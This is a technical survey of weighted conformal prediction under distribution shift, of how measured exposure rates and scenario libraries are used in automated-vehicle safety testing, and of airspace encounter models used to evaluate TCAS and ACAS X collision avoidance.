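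Clipping is most useful when the weights vary widely and the largest are rare. Wang and Goel describe a single parameter $x$ between 0 and 1 that the catalogue covers evenly, while real use is concentrated near zero, so the weight at $x$ is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$. The weights have no upper limit, but capping them at $B$ raises the engineers' target by only $1/(4B)$. With a cap of 10, the target rises from 90% to 92.5%.

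The researchers learn the clipped weights directly, instead of estimating the full ratio and clipping it afterwards. The number of labelled cases they need then grows roughly with the square of the cap, however large the true weights are. They search for the weights within a family of functions chosen in advance. If the true ratio is not in that family, coverage can still fall short by an amount they cannot estimate.

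They tried the method on wildlife camera photographs with an 80% coverage target, using 20 camera locations for calibration and 20 new ones for testing. Over 30 trials, ordinary conformal prediction fell clearly short of the target on average. Weighted prediction averaged close to 80% coverage with and without clipping, but clipping gave the most consistent results. With caps of 40 and 80, coverage fell well below the target.

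In a second experiment, on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, Wang and Goel split the data by the share of residents from one racial group at a time. For the splits by Hispanic and Asian population, clipping kept coverage near 80%, while unclipped weights gave very erratic results. For the split by Black population, coverage fell far below 80% with low caps, but not with high caps or unclipped weights. They suspect that their family of functions did not contain the true ratio. A lower cap is not always safer, and a cap that works for one shift may fail for another.

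### Heavy-tailed weights

Engineers normally expect four times as many cases to halve the random error in coverage. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that, for known weights, this rate holds if and only if the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is finite. This divergence measures how far real use is from the catalogue. If the weights are scaled to average 1 over the catalogue distribution, their squares average $1+\chi^2$. The condition doesn't depend on the largest weight, and the weights can be unbounded.

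$\chi^2$ is always finite on a fixed grid with no zero catalogue shares, but it can be infinite when the parameters are continuous. In the example with weight $1/(2\sqrt{x})$, the weight is finite at every $x$ above zero, but the average squared weight is infinite.

Pournaderi also analyzes still heavier tails, where the probability of a weight above $t$ falls roughly like $t^{-p}$ with $p$ between 1 and 2. If, among the most extreme cases, the scores no longer depend on the weights, the error shrinks like $m^{-(1-1/p)}$ for $m$ calibration cases, up to a slowly changing factor. For $p=1.5$, halving the error takes eight times as many cases, and reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many instead of a hundred. The errors also no longer follow a normal distribution, so the usual safety margins are invalid.

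The effective sample size does not reliably reveal this. It is finite for any actual catalogue, even if $\chi^2$ is infinite, and a single new case with a very large weight can reduce it sharply.

### The calibration set actually drawn

The conformal bound holds on average over calibration sets, so a manufacturer's one set may give coverage below the target. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) studies how far coverage can fall below the target for all but a small fraction of calibration sets when the weights are known.

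Part of the answer applies to every method that sets a threshold from the calibration data. For any given shift, there are scores for which the typical error is at least a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+\chi^2)\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m}} .$$

This is the ordinary error with $m$ replaced by $m/(1+\chi^2)$. For the catalogue of 950 critical and 50 routine cases, $1+\chi^2$ is about 18, which reduces $m$ from 1,000 to about 55, the same effective sample size as before. Effective sample size began as a rule of thumb, and this result shows that some of the loss it measures is unavoidable.

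Pournaderi also gives explicit guarantees. With 1,000 representative cases and a 90% target, coverage is at least 87% for at least 95% of calibration sets. With the critical-heavy catalogue, the same formula guarantees only 74%. The margin here is so large that even raising the target to 100% would not certify 90% coverage.

A large weight does less harm when it affects few cases in use. In the example where a group grows from 0.05% of the catalogue to 1% of use, the largest weight is 21 but $\chi^2$ is only 0.2. An older method draws a representative subsample by keeping each case with probability proportional to its weight, which here would keep about 5% of the catalogue. In the reactor calculation, the largest ratio also determined the whole penalty. Pournaderi's bound for a 95% coverage target depends instead on the average weight in the 5% of use where weights are largest, which is 5.2.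 The target already tolerates misses in 5% of cases, so a group with 1% of use can account for at most a fifth of the tolerated misses.

Some catalogues can also do better than the $\chi^2$ penalty suggests, because the penalty describes unfavourable scores. If all the misses occur in critical cases, testing many critical cases is efficient, which is the idea behind importance sampling in driving tests. At 99% coverage, the variance formula in Pournaderi's later paper would then give the critical-heavy catalogue the precision of about 4,300 representative cases. But the engineers would have to know beforehand that the system never misses in routine use. Fifty routine cases without a miss only show, at 95% confidence, that the routine miss rate is below about 6%.

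### When better weights give a worse report

Meghrazi and Li (2026) show in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* that average error can be a misleading measure of estimated weights. Their method fixes the size of the prediction set, for example three possible diagnoses for a doctor to check, and reports how often such sets will miss. Under a condition that makes every miss count in full, the reported rate is the weight of the missed calibration cases divided by the total weight, so errors in the weights of the other cases matter only if they change the total.

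Take 100 calibration cases, 10 of them missed, and suppose for simplicity that every true weight is 1. The correct report is 10%.

| Estimated weights | Mean squared error | Reported miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for 45 covered cases, 1.5 for the other 45, and 1 for the missed cases | 0.225 | 10% |
| 1 for all covered cases and 0.5 for the missed cases | 0.025 | 5.3% |

The second set of weights has a ninth of the first set's error, but it gives an estimate of about half the true miss rate. Meghrazi and Li saw the same effect in an experiment with a shift towards harder inputs. Calibrating the classifier that supplied the weights reduced the weights' mean squared error but made the resulting estimate less accurate.

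An ordinary weighted threshold has a similar weakness because it depends on how much weight lies above it. If the estimated weights are too small for the hardest cases, the threshold will be too low, even if the weights are accurate for nearly all other cases.

As a remedy, Meghrazi and Li estimate the ratio from the model's scores for the possible answers instead of from the full input, which is easier because there are far fewer numbers to compare. On deliberately corrupted images, this brought the reported miss rates closer to the true ones for two image models and three set sizes, though they still tended to be too low. A model can remain confident on a blurred image and be wrong more often than it was on clean images with the same scores, and weights based on those scores cannot correct for this.

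### What unlabelled field data can show

Engineers can run several checks on field records without knowing the correct answers. They can compute the effective sample size and see which cases carry most of the weight. They can look for field cases that have no similar case in the catalogue, and count how often the method would return every possible answer. They can also test whether the weighted catalogue matches new field records, both on individual parameters and on combinations of them.

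Once the engineers have the weights, they can estimate some quantities from unlabelled catalogue cases alone. Wang and Goel estimate the loss from clipping by subtracting the average clipped weight from 1. Pournaderi calculates confidence limits for $\chi^2$ and for the average of the largest weights, and allows for their uncertainty in the coverage guarantee. These limits require a known maximum weight. The largest weight in a sample does not establish that maximum, because a rarer condition may have a larger weight.

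As with a grid, unlabelled data cannot reveal a change in outcomes under the same recorded conditions. A worn camera lens could double the distance errors without changing the distribution of speed, rain or light. Meghrazi and Li note that a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled field data cannot be determined without some assumption about how the field differs.

Testing such an assumption requires field cases with known answers. If a team can label 55 cases drawn at random from current use, it can also calibrate on them directly. At a 90% target, these 55 cases would give about the same precision as the critical-heavy catalogue of 1,000, and the team would not have to estimate weights or assume that outcomes under given conditions have stayed the same.

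## Road driving: measured exposure rates and weighted scenario libraries

A random sample of 55 labelled field cases can be enough to calibrate a system for everyday use, but it is unlikely to include a car swerving into a gap ten metres ahead. Engineers who test automated vehicles therefore collect dangerous situations on purpose, and they need separate evidence of how often each kind occurs. Researchers can film traffic or fit cars with sensors to measure exposure rates, the number of times a vehicle meets each kind of scenario per hour or kilometre. If every encounter belongs to exactly one kind, dividing each rate by the sum of the rates gives the operating share that a weighted coverage bound needs.

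### TNO's two measures

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has published one measure of scenario coverage and another of exposure. The coverage measure comes from *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), which uses HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. The researchers took each of 109,986 cars and trucks in turn as the vehicle of interest and searched its surroundings for ten categories of scenario, such as the cut-in, in which another vehicle changes lane and becomes the one directly ahead. They found 237,497 scenarios and labelled them using 18 tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside in the left lane".

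Ten categories and 18 tags make 180 pairs. These work like cells, except that a scenario with several tags belongs to several pairs. If $N_j$ is the number of scenarios in pair $j$ and $n$ is the number required, the measure is

$$\text{coverage}(n)=\frac{1}{180\,n}\sum_{j=1}^{180}\min(n,N_j).$$

HighD has 100% scenario coverage at $n=10$. The rarest pair contains 12 scenarios and the most common contains 102,308, but each counts as 10 in the formula. Scenario coverage would therefore still be 100% if only ten scenarios were kept for each pair, at most 1,800 in all, even though this would discard more than 99% of the collection and the record of how often each pair occurs.

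The result also depends on how broad the categories are. The ten categories covered about 75% of the recorded time, and adding a "no vehicle ahead" category would have raised this to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a category as vague as "driving on a motorway" can have the same effect while missing important details.

TNO measures exposure as the expected number of encounters per hour. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) calculates it from 63 hours of driving. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times in a car with radars and a camera. The car met a braking vehicle ahead 1,300 times (20.6 per hour), a cut-in 297 times (4.7 per hour) and a slower vehicle ahead 291 times (4.6 per hour).

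*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review by TNO and partners, lists coverage and exposure as two of six separate types of metric. It recommends using coverage to show that tests span the operating domain, and exposure to weight the results in the safety argument.

### What the rules ask about exposure

UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. Such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Whether a collision is foreseeable depends on its frequency, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold.

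De Gelder and Op den Camp propose a way to define which conditions count as foreseeable. They choose a threshold, such as once in 100 hours, and look for a range of conditions such that encounters fall outside it no more often than that. Everything inside the range counts as foreseeable. A vehicle encounters braking vehicles 20.6 times per hour, so with a threshold of once in 100 hours, the range has to contain 99.95% of those encounters.

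The limit for foreseeable braking depends heavily on how the analyst extends the data to rare events. With a threshold of once in 100 hours, one statistical method gave a limit of 5.4 metres per second squared and another gave 3.4. The two ranges are not fully comparable, because the first method also limits the vehicle's speed. De Gelder and Op den Camp say that a threshold of once in 100 hours requires roughly 100 hours of data, and they had 63. A large fleet would need a much stricter threshold, because at once in 100 hours, a thousand cars each driving ten hours a day would together leave the foreseeable range about 100 times a day in this category alone.

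"Preventable" means preventable by a skilled and attentive human driver. An assessor can compare the system with that driver on average, giving common scenarios more weight, or scenario by scenario, without considering frequency.

The 2025 review also describes how other rules treat frequency. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, sorts situations into exposure classes. The highest class is for situations that almost certainly occur on every drive, and the three below it are for medium, low and very low probability, about a factor of ten apart. These classes are adequate for ranking hazards but too coarse for a coverage bound, because a factor of ten could be the difference between a 2% share and a 20% share. The UN's general framework for assessing automated driving emphasizes coverage and representativeness, much as EASA does in aviation. It also includes monitoring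 after release, which the review suggests using to check the exposure rates assumed in the safety case.

### A pass mark that depends on exposure

In Britain, the MUSICC project built a scenario database for approving automated vehicles. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed rules for deciding whether a vehicle passes. Some are absolute, such as the rule that a single collision fails the vehicle if all other road users behave reasonably. When others behave unreasonably, even a good driver may crash, so the proposal sets a tolerated rate of collisions.

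Scenarios in the database have several levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a cyclist swerves into the lane", and a concrete scenario fixes every speed and distance. Each functional scenario carries an exposure $e$ and a distribution $p(x)$, which gives the probability of each concrete version in real traffic. (Elsewhere in these sections, $p$ stands for shares of the catalogue.) Testers draw concrete scenarios from this distribution. If the regulator tolerates $\lambda$ serious outcomes per hour, the allowed failure probability per encounter is

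$$\text{allowed failure probability}=\frac{\lambda}{e}.$$

Suppose the regulator tolerates one serious crash per million hours, and the database puts swerving cyclists at one per ten hours. The vehicle may then crash in one encounter out of 100,000. If it actually meets a swerving cyclist every hour, a vehicle that only just passes will crash once per 100,000 hours, ten times the tolerated rate. In general,

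$$\text{actual crash rate}=\lambda\times\frac{\text{true exposure}}{\text{assumed exposure}},$$

so a tenfold underestimate of exposure leads to a tenfold breach. The tests give no warning, because the proportion of failed tests is the same whatever the exposure. The mistake also makes the test campaign too short. At 95% confidence, showing a failure probability of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, while the correct limit would have required three million.

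Myers and Saigol allow for chance in the test results. In their example, the allowed failure probability is one in ten million, and the vehicle has no serious crash in ten million tests. A vehicle exactly at the limit would achieve this 37% of the time, so the result does not prove that the vehicle is safe enough. Two crashes would not prove that it is too dangerous, since a vehicle at the limit has at least two 26% of the time. (The paper gives 18%, which is the probability of exactly two.) These calculations treat the exposure as known.

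The tolerated rate applies to each functional scenario separately, so the number of failures allowed also depends on how the database divides up the scenarios. Splitting "a cyclist swerves" into ten equally common versions would reduce the exposure to each tenfold and so allow ten times as many failures per encounter. To prevent this, a regulator would have to fix the list of scenarios in advance or divide an overall limit among them.

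Under the proposal, testers can run any number of tests in each functional scenario, provided that the concrete versions are representative. Group-weighted conformal prediction similarly allows any number of cases per cell but requires them to be drawn at random within each cell.

### Testing dangerous scenarios more often

Most encounters on the road are easy, so drawing test scenarios at their natural frequency wastes nearly all of the tests. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and then corrects for the difference.

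The researchers score each scenario by multiplying its frequency in real traffic by the probability that a simulated stand-in for the tested car crashes in it. They base the stand-in on data from human drivers because testers do not yet know how the real car will behave. Scenarios with high enough scores form the library. Testers draw from the library in proportion to the scores, but occasionally pick a scenario from outside it in case the real car has weaknesses that the stand-in lacks.

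Let $q(x)$ be the frequency of scenario $x$ in real use, $p(x)$ its frequency in the tests and $f(x)$ the probability that the tested car crashes in it. After $n$ tests, the estimated crash rate per encounter is

$$\hat F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

In a single run, the testers replace $f(x_i)$ with 1 if there is a crash and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the same weight as in weighted conformal prediction. Feng and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average if every possible scenario has some chance of being selected. The proof assumes that the real frequencies are known.

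A simplified example shows why fewer tests are needed. Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is tight, the car crashes in 1% of tight cut-ins, and it never crashes in ordinary ones. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. Estimating it to within 30%, at 95% confidence, takes about 43 crashes, or 4.3 million cut-ins at natural frequency. If nine tests in ten are tight cut-ins, about 4,700 tests are enough.

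*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to cut-ins, motorway exits and car-following. The cut-in data came from recordings from 98 cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which contained 414,770 events. These were sorted by gap and speed difference into a grid of 3,420 scenarios. In all three applications, the method was faster than simulated road testing by "multiple magnitudes" at the same accuracy. In a follow-up, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), the cut-in library contained 342 scenarios, about 10% of the total.

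Like the catalogue of 950 critical and 50 routine cases, the 4,700 tests in the example would be inefficient for calibrating a conformal predictor, because their effective sample size would be only about 470.

The savings also depend on testers guessing correctly where the car is weak. In the example, a crash in an ordinary cut-in would carry about 9,000 times the weight of a crash in a tight one. Suppose the car crashes in one ordinary cut-in out of 10,000. The true crash rate is then eleven times higher, but there is a 95% chance that all 470 ordinary tests will pass and the estimate will stay near the old value. The estimate is still right on average over many campaigns, because the few that catch such a crash greatly overestimate the rate.

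*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. It concludes that testing only extreme cases is not enough.

### A car that changes its own encounters

An automated car may meet a different mix of situations from the one in field records of human drivers, because its own driving influences what others do around it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot, which makes a cut-in more likely. A car that brakes hard to avoid one collision may also cause a rear-end collision. Liu and colleagues argue from driving situations, not measured encounter rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

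A fixed list of exposure rates cannot capture this, since the rates belong to whoever was driving when the researchers collected them. Liu and colleagues therefore simulate whole stretches of traffic in which the other vehicles react to the tested car. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the probability of a simulated episode as

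$$P(x)=P(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{T}P(u_k\mid s_k),$$

where $s_k$ describes the positions and speeds of all the vehicles at step $k$ and $u_k$ the actions of the other vehicles. The tested car affects $s_k$, and therefore affects how likely the others are to cut in or brake. If it lingers in blind spots, it will meet more cut-ins without anyone having to enter a higher rate.

To save time, the simulator makes one selected vehicle more likely to perform dangerous manoeuvres while the others behave naturally. Each episode's result then gets a weight, as in the scenario libraries.

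The testers now need to know how likely drivers are to take each action in each situation, instead of how often each scenario occurs. Errors in these probabilities multiply. If a crash requires three unusual actions in a row, and the simulator gives each action half its real probability, that crash will occur one-eighth as often in simulation as in real traffic. The 2025 paper reports that the simulated traffic reproduced realistic crash rates and crash types, which is a useful check on the overall result. It is weaker evidence about crashes involving an automated car, since people may react differently to one than to a human driver.

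*TeraSim* (2025), which describes a simulator of this kind, is too sweeping in claiming that methods based on predefined scenarios cannot give an unbiased crash rate. Weighted scenarios can, if their frequencies are right and the tested car does not change them. Simulators still have an advantage when the car does change the frequencies, but they also have frequency problems. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists distributional bias among the faults of existing simulations of dangerous traffic.

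Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, expect that a growing share of automated cars could shift the frequencies of speeds, gaps and other traffic parameters. A large deployment might then make the rates measured before it out of date.

### Three sightings in 1,000 hours

Even when traffic stays the same, a rare scenario may appear too few times to give a precise rate. Suppose an instrumented car encounters a pedestrian on the motorway three times in 1,000 hours. The best estimate is three encounters per 1,000 hours, but chance could easily have produced one more or one fewer. If encounters occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is then the rate at which three or more encounters would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper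 end is the rate at which three or fewer would.

| Sightings | Hours of driving | Estimate per 1,000 hours | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 3 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| 300 | 100,000 | 3 | 2.7 to 3.4 |

Narrowing the range to within about 10% of the estimate takes about 380 sightings, or nearly 130,000 hours of driving at this rate. If the scenario never appears in 1,000 hours, its rate could still be as high as three per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence.

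Under the MUSICC formula, a true rate of 8.8 instead of 3 would lead to almost three times the tolerated number of crashes. An assessor can guard against this by dividing by 8.8 from the start, but would then need almost three times as many tests. The same error hardly affects a 90% coverage bound. TNO's test car met about 30 scenarios of the three measured kinds per hour, so the higher rate would raise the pedestrian scenario's share of encounters by only about 0.02 percentage points.

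The Poisson range is too narrow if encounters come in clusters, for example during rush hour. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that estimates the uncertainty from how much the count varies between hours of driving. The 2025 review notes that researchers have seldom discussed the uncertainty of exposure rates for automated driving.

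### How often conditions occur together

An exposure rate for cut-ins does not show how many are close, fast and on a wet road. The MUSICC proposal and the weighting formula both need the joint distribution of such parameters for every functional scenario. According to the 2025 review, analysts often assume that the parameters are independent, because estimating many of them together takes a lot of data.

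In highD, multiplying the separate frequencies of two features overestimates one combination by a factor of 2.5. Another vehicle is alongside in the left lane at the start of 4.7% of all scenarios. One of the ten categories, a lane change with a vehicle behind in the adjacent lane, has 2,156 scenarios. If the two features were independent, about 102 of these would start with a vehicle alongside on the left. Only 40 do, presumably because drivers tend to wait until the space beside them is clear. For two features that tend to occur together, multiplying their frequencies would give an underestimate.

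Feng and colleagues avoid the problem for cut-ins by counting gap and speed difference together, but this works only for a few parameters. Adding three more with ten ranges each would turn the 3,420 cells into 3.42 million, with an average of one recorded event for every eight cells. Even on the original grid, a scenario that makes up one cut-in in a million would be expected to appear only 0.4 times among the 414,770 events. The researchers mention critical scenarios with frequencies between one in a million and one in a billion. Such frequencies can't be estimated by counting events in a data set of this size, so they have to come from a fitted curve or a model.

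### Other roads and other hours

De Gelder and Op den Camp collected all 63 hours of their data by day and in good weather. They warn that the rates may not hold under other conditions, and the data provide no evidence about rates at night or in rain.

TNO's two data sets allow a rough comparison between types of road. HighD contains slightly more than 40,000 km of driving, all on motorways. The other contains 6,000 km on urban roads, rural roads and highways, from driving the 50 km route 120 times. The percentages below are shares of the three kinds of scenario only.

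| Scenario | HighD, per 1,000 km | Fixed route, per 1,000 km | HighD, share | Fixed route, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 509 | 217 | 71.7% | 68.9% |
| Cut-in | 75 | 50 | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 126 | 49 | 17.8% | 15.4% |

The rates on the motorways are between 1.5 and 2.6 times as high. The recording method may explain part of the difference. The drones followed each vehicle for only about 400 metres on average, so the search could count one long braking manoeuvre several times, once for each following vehicle. Cut-ins are the fairest comparison because they are brief.

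The shares are much closer than the rates. Only 5.2% of encounters would have to change category to turn one mix into the other. If engineers weighted a conformal predictor by the HighD shares and used it on the fixed route, the error in the shares would therefore reduce coverage by at most 5.2 percentage points, provided that cases within each category had the same distribution in both settings. Similar shares do not similarly limit the error in crashes per kilometre, because twice as many encounters per kilometre mean twice as many crashes at the same failure probability.

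### Errors that the error bars leave out

Testers who use importance sampling normally stop when the error bar around the crash rate is small enough. The error bar is calculated from the variation in the test results, and wrong scenario frequencies don't necessarily increase that variation.

In the simplified cut-in example, suppose the figure of one tight cut-in per 1,000 came from three sightings among 3,000. The true frequency could plausibly be 0.2 to 2.9 times that figure, and the true crash rate could differ from its estimate by the same factor. The error bar of plus or minus 30% after 4,700 tests does not include this uncertainty. Ten times as many tests would reduce the error bar to about 10% but would not correct any error in the frequency.

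Feng and colleagues' formulas show an extreme version of this. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the stand-in car crashes in scenario $x$, and let $W$ be the sum of $s(x)\,q(x)$ over the library. If the testers draw only from the library, the test frequency is $p(x)=s(x)\,q(x)/W$, and each weight becomes

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{W}{s(x)}.$$

If the stand-in behaves exactly like the tested car, and the testers can measure the crash probability in each scenario, every test contributes the same number, $W$. Feng and colleagues prove that the variance is then zero and a single test would be enough. But $W$ is a sum over the assumed frequencies, so if they are all a third of their true values, the estimate will also be a third of its true value, even though its variance is zero.

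TNO's figures for human drivers are precise but imply an implausible collision rate. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated a skilled and attentive driver and used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a collision, which was 0.078% when a vehicle ahead braked and 0.21% in a cut-in. Multiplied by the exposure rates of 20.6 and 4.7 per hour, these probabilities give one collision in about 39 hours, or nine a year for someone who drives an hour a day. The standard error from the simulations is only about 5%, so the driver model, the fitted frequencies of extreme events or both must be badly wrong. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and say that the simple driver model may make the results less realistic.

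The 2024 TNO report goes further than most by combining the uncertainty from limited driving data with that from a limited number of simulations. The combined range does not cover other possible errors that the report lists, including scenarios that the search missed, inaccurate simulations and an operating domain that differs from the place of use.

De Gelder and colleagues point out that with importance sampling, testers can recalculate the collision probability using different driving data without repeating the simulations. A manufacturer could therefore store every test result and publish the crash rate under each of several plausible sets of scenario frequencies. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer could use their encounter counts to see which set is closest.

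## Airspace encounter models: scenarios drawn at observed frequencies

A car manufacturer has to collect encounter counts from its own fleet, but ground radar routinely records air traffic. Since the early 1980s, researchers have used these records to build encounter models, which describe statistically how two aircraft move in the last minute before a possible collision. An encounter model generates each kind of situation about as often as it occurs in the sky, whereas the DLR criterion requires one case in each cell of the VerticalCAS domain. If the model is accurate, cases drawn from it at random are exchangeable with future encounters, as a coverage bound requires.

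### From radar tracks to simulated encounters

MIT Lincoln Laboratory built the encounter model that much later work relies on. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes the model, which uses nine months of data from more than 120 radars across the United States. It covers encounters in which both aircraft carry a transponder, a device that answers radar signals with an identity code and an altitude, and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. The data include about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individually assigned codes.

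Software joined the radar returns into tracks and searched for pairs of aircraft that came close enough to be relevant to TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners. The first search found 5.16 million pairs. The researchers removed poor-quality tracks and pairs in which both pilots were flying by sight without air traffic control. They also removed pairs that were close on purpose, such as aircraft in formation or on approach to parallel runways. This left 411,867 encounters.

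Sixteen variables describe each encounter, including the altitude layer, the speeds of both aircraft, the angle between their paths and the distances by which they miss each other. Dividing the variables into ranges gives about 450 billion combinations, some of them impossible, which is too many to estimate the frequency of each by counting encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities for each variable depend directly on at most five others. The horizontal miss distance, for example, depends directly only on the vertical miss distance and the altitude layer. An algorithm searched for the network that best fitted the data.

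A second network describes how turn rates and vertical rates change from one second to the next. Generating an encounter takes five steps.

1. Draw an altitude layer at its observed frequency.
2. Draw the other variables in order, each from the table for the values already drawn. In the lowest layer, for example, the airspace around a major airport (Class B) has a probability of 11.4%.
3. Draw exact values uniformly within the chosen ranges. If a range includes zero, use zero.
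4. Use the second network to draw the manoeuvres of both aircraft, second by second.
5. Place the aircraft so that they will pass at the chosen distances if neither takes avoiding action.

The researchers add one to every count in the tables, so that no combination has zero probability just because the radars never recorded it. The model's full support is therefore assumed rather than observed, and the added counts hardly change the frequencies. They also give a small probability to some combinations that cannot occur. For example, the model gives an encounter between 18,000 and 29,000 feet about a 0.013% probability of being in Class B airspace.

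To check the model, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared 10,000 generated encounters with the radar data on features that are not variables in the model. The aircraft crossed in altitude in 11.4% of generated encounters and 12.5% of real ones, which is a good match. Encounters in which the aircraft are already close 40 seconds beforehand, which are difficult for TCAS, made up 0.56% of the generated set and 0.34% of the real one. This difference is too large to be chance, and it means the model generates these encounters about 1.6 times as often as they occur in the radar data.

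### The risk ratio and the need for weights

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The risk ratio is the probability of this per encounter when a collision avoidance system is in use, divided by the probability without one. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites simulations in which TCAS reduced the risk about 8-fold when one aircraft carried it and 62-fold when both did and their pilots followed its advice. These are risk ratios of about 0.13 and 0.016.

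The number of encounters per flight hour cancels out of the risk ratio, but the mix of encounters does not. To estimate near mid-air collisions per hour, engineers also need the encounter rate. In the 2008 data, this was about one encounter per 45 flight hours. (The report gives 48, but its own counts imply 45.)

Most encounters would end with the aircraft far apart even if nobody reacted. Researchers therefore use importance sampling, as in the driving tests, to simulate more close passes, and correct for this with a weight $w_i$ for each encounter. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, calculate the risk ratio as

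$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}.$$

The weights matter because a collision avoidance system can also cause near mid-air collisions. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (Underhill, Maki and colleagues, 2023) separates unresolved cases, which would have happened anyway, from induced cases, which happen only because an aircraft manoeuvred. In an invented example, one encounter in 100 is on course for a near mid-air collision, but researchers simulate equal numbers of encounters that are and are not on course for one.

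| | On course for a near mid-air collision | Safe if nobody manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real encounters | 1% | 99% |
| Simulated encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight of each | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Near mid-air collisions without the system | 10,000 | 0 |
| Near mid-air collisions with the system | 500 | 5 |

The risk ratio is 505/10,000, or 0.05, without weights and 19.9/200, or 0.10, with them. The five induced cases account for half the remaining risk because they come from the kind of encounter that pilots meet 99% of the time. With only five such cases, chance alone could put the weighted ratio anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.17.

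### ACAS X on three encounter sets

ACAS X is a newer family of collision avoidance systems. It replaces the hand-written rules of TCAS with a table, optimised in advance by a computer, that scores each possible manoeuvre. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, reduced near mid-air collisions by 17% to 54% relative to TCAS.

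| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Per 100,000 encounters with TCAS | Per 100,000 encounters with ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 44 | 36 | 17% |
| Lincoln Laboratory model | 6.0 million | 22 | 17 | 20% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 | 54% |

The highest figure comes from a set named after SA01, a weakness in TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) defines SA01 as TCAS failing to reverse some of its advice when a reversal is necessary. For example, TCAS may tell a pilot to climb when the other aircraft is also climbing and the pilot should descend instead. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, credit European analysts with reporting the problem and proposing a correction. The comparison uses TCAS version 7.1, which has improved reversal logic, but near mid-air collisions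 are still about 100 to 200 times as common in this set as in the other two.

The two larger sets give similar reductions, so 17% to 20% is the better guide to ordinary traffic. But a small error in the frequency of difficult encounters would change the estimated reduction considerably. If SA01 encounters made up an extra 0.5% of the Lincoln Laboratory set, they would cause about half of all near mid-air collisions under TCAS, and the reduction from ACAS Xa would rise from 20% to 37%.

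ACAS X's developers spent 15 months alternating between simulated tests and adjustments to the system. This tuning could make the system do better on familiar encounters than on new ones, so results from other data are useful. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) adapts the Lincoln Laboratory model to Europe with more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, because European and American traffic differ too much to share one model. A slightly revised ACAS Xa provided a safety benefit of 16% to 24% over TCAS when pilots followed its advice, close to the results from the two larger American comparisons.

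The benefit rose to about 47% when one pilot ignored the advice, so the average also depends on how often pilots do this. The benefit also varies with altitude. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS was slightly better when both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL judged ACAS Xa acceptable because this loss was about a tenth of the overall benefit or less. That comparison depends on the mix of altitudes and equipment in European traffic.

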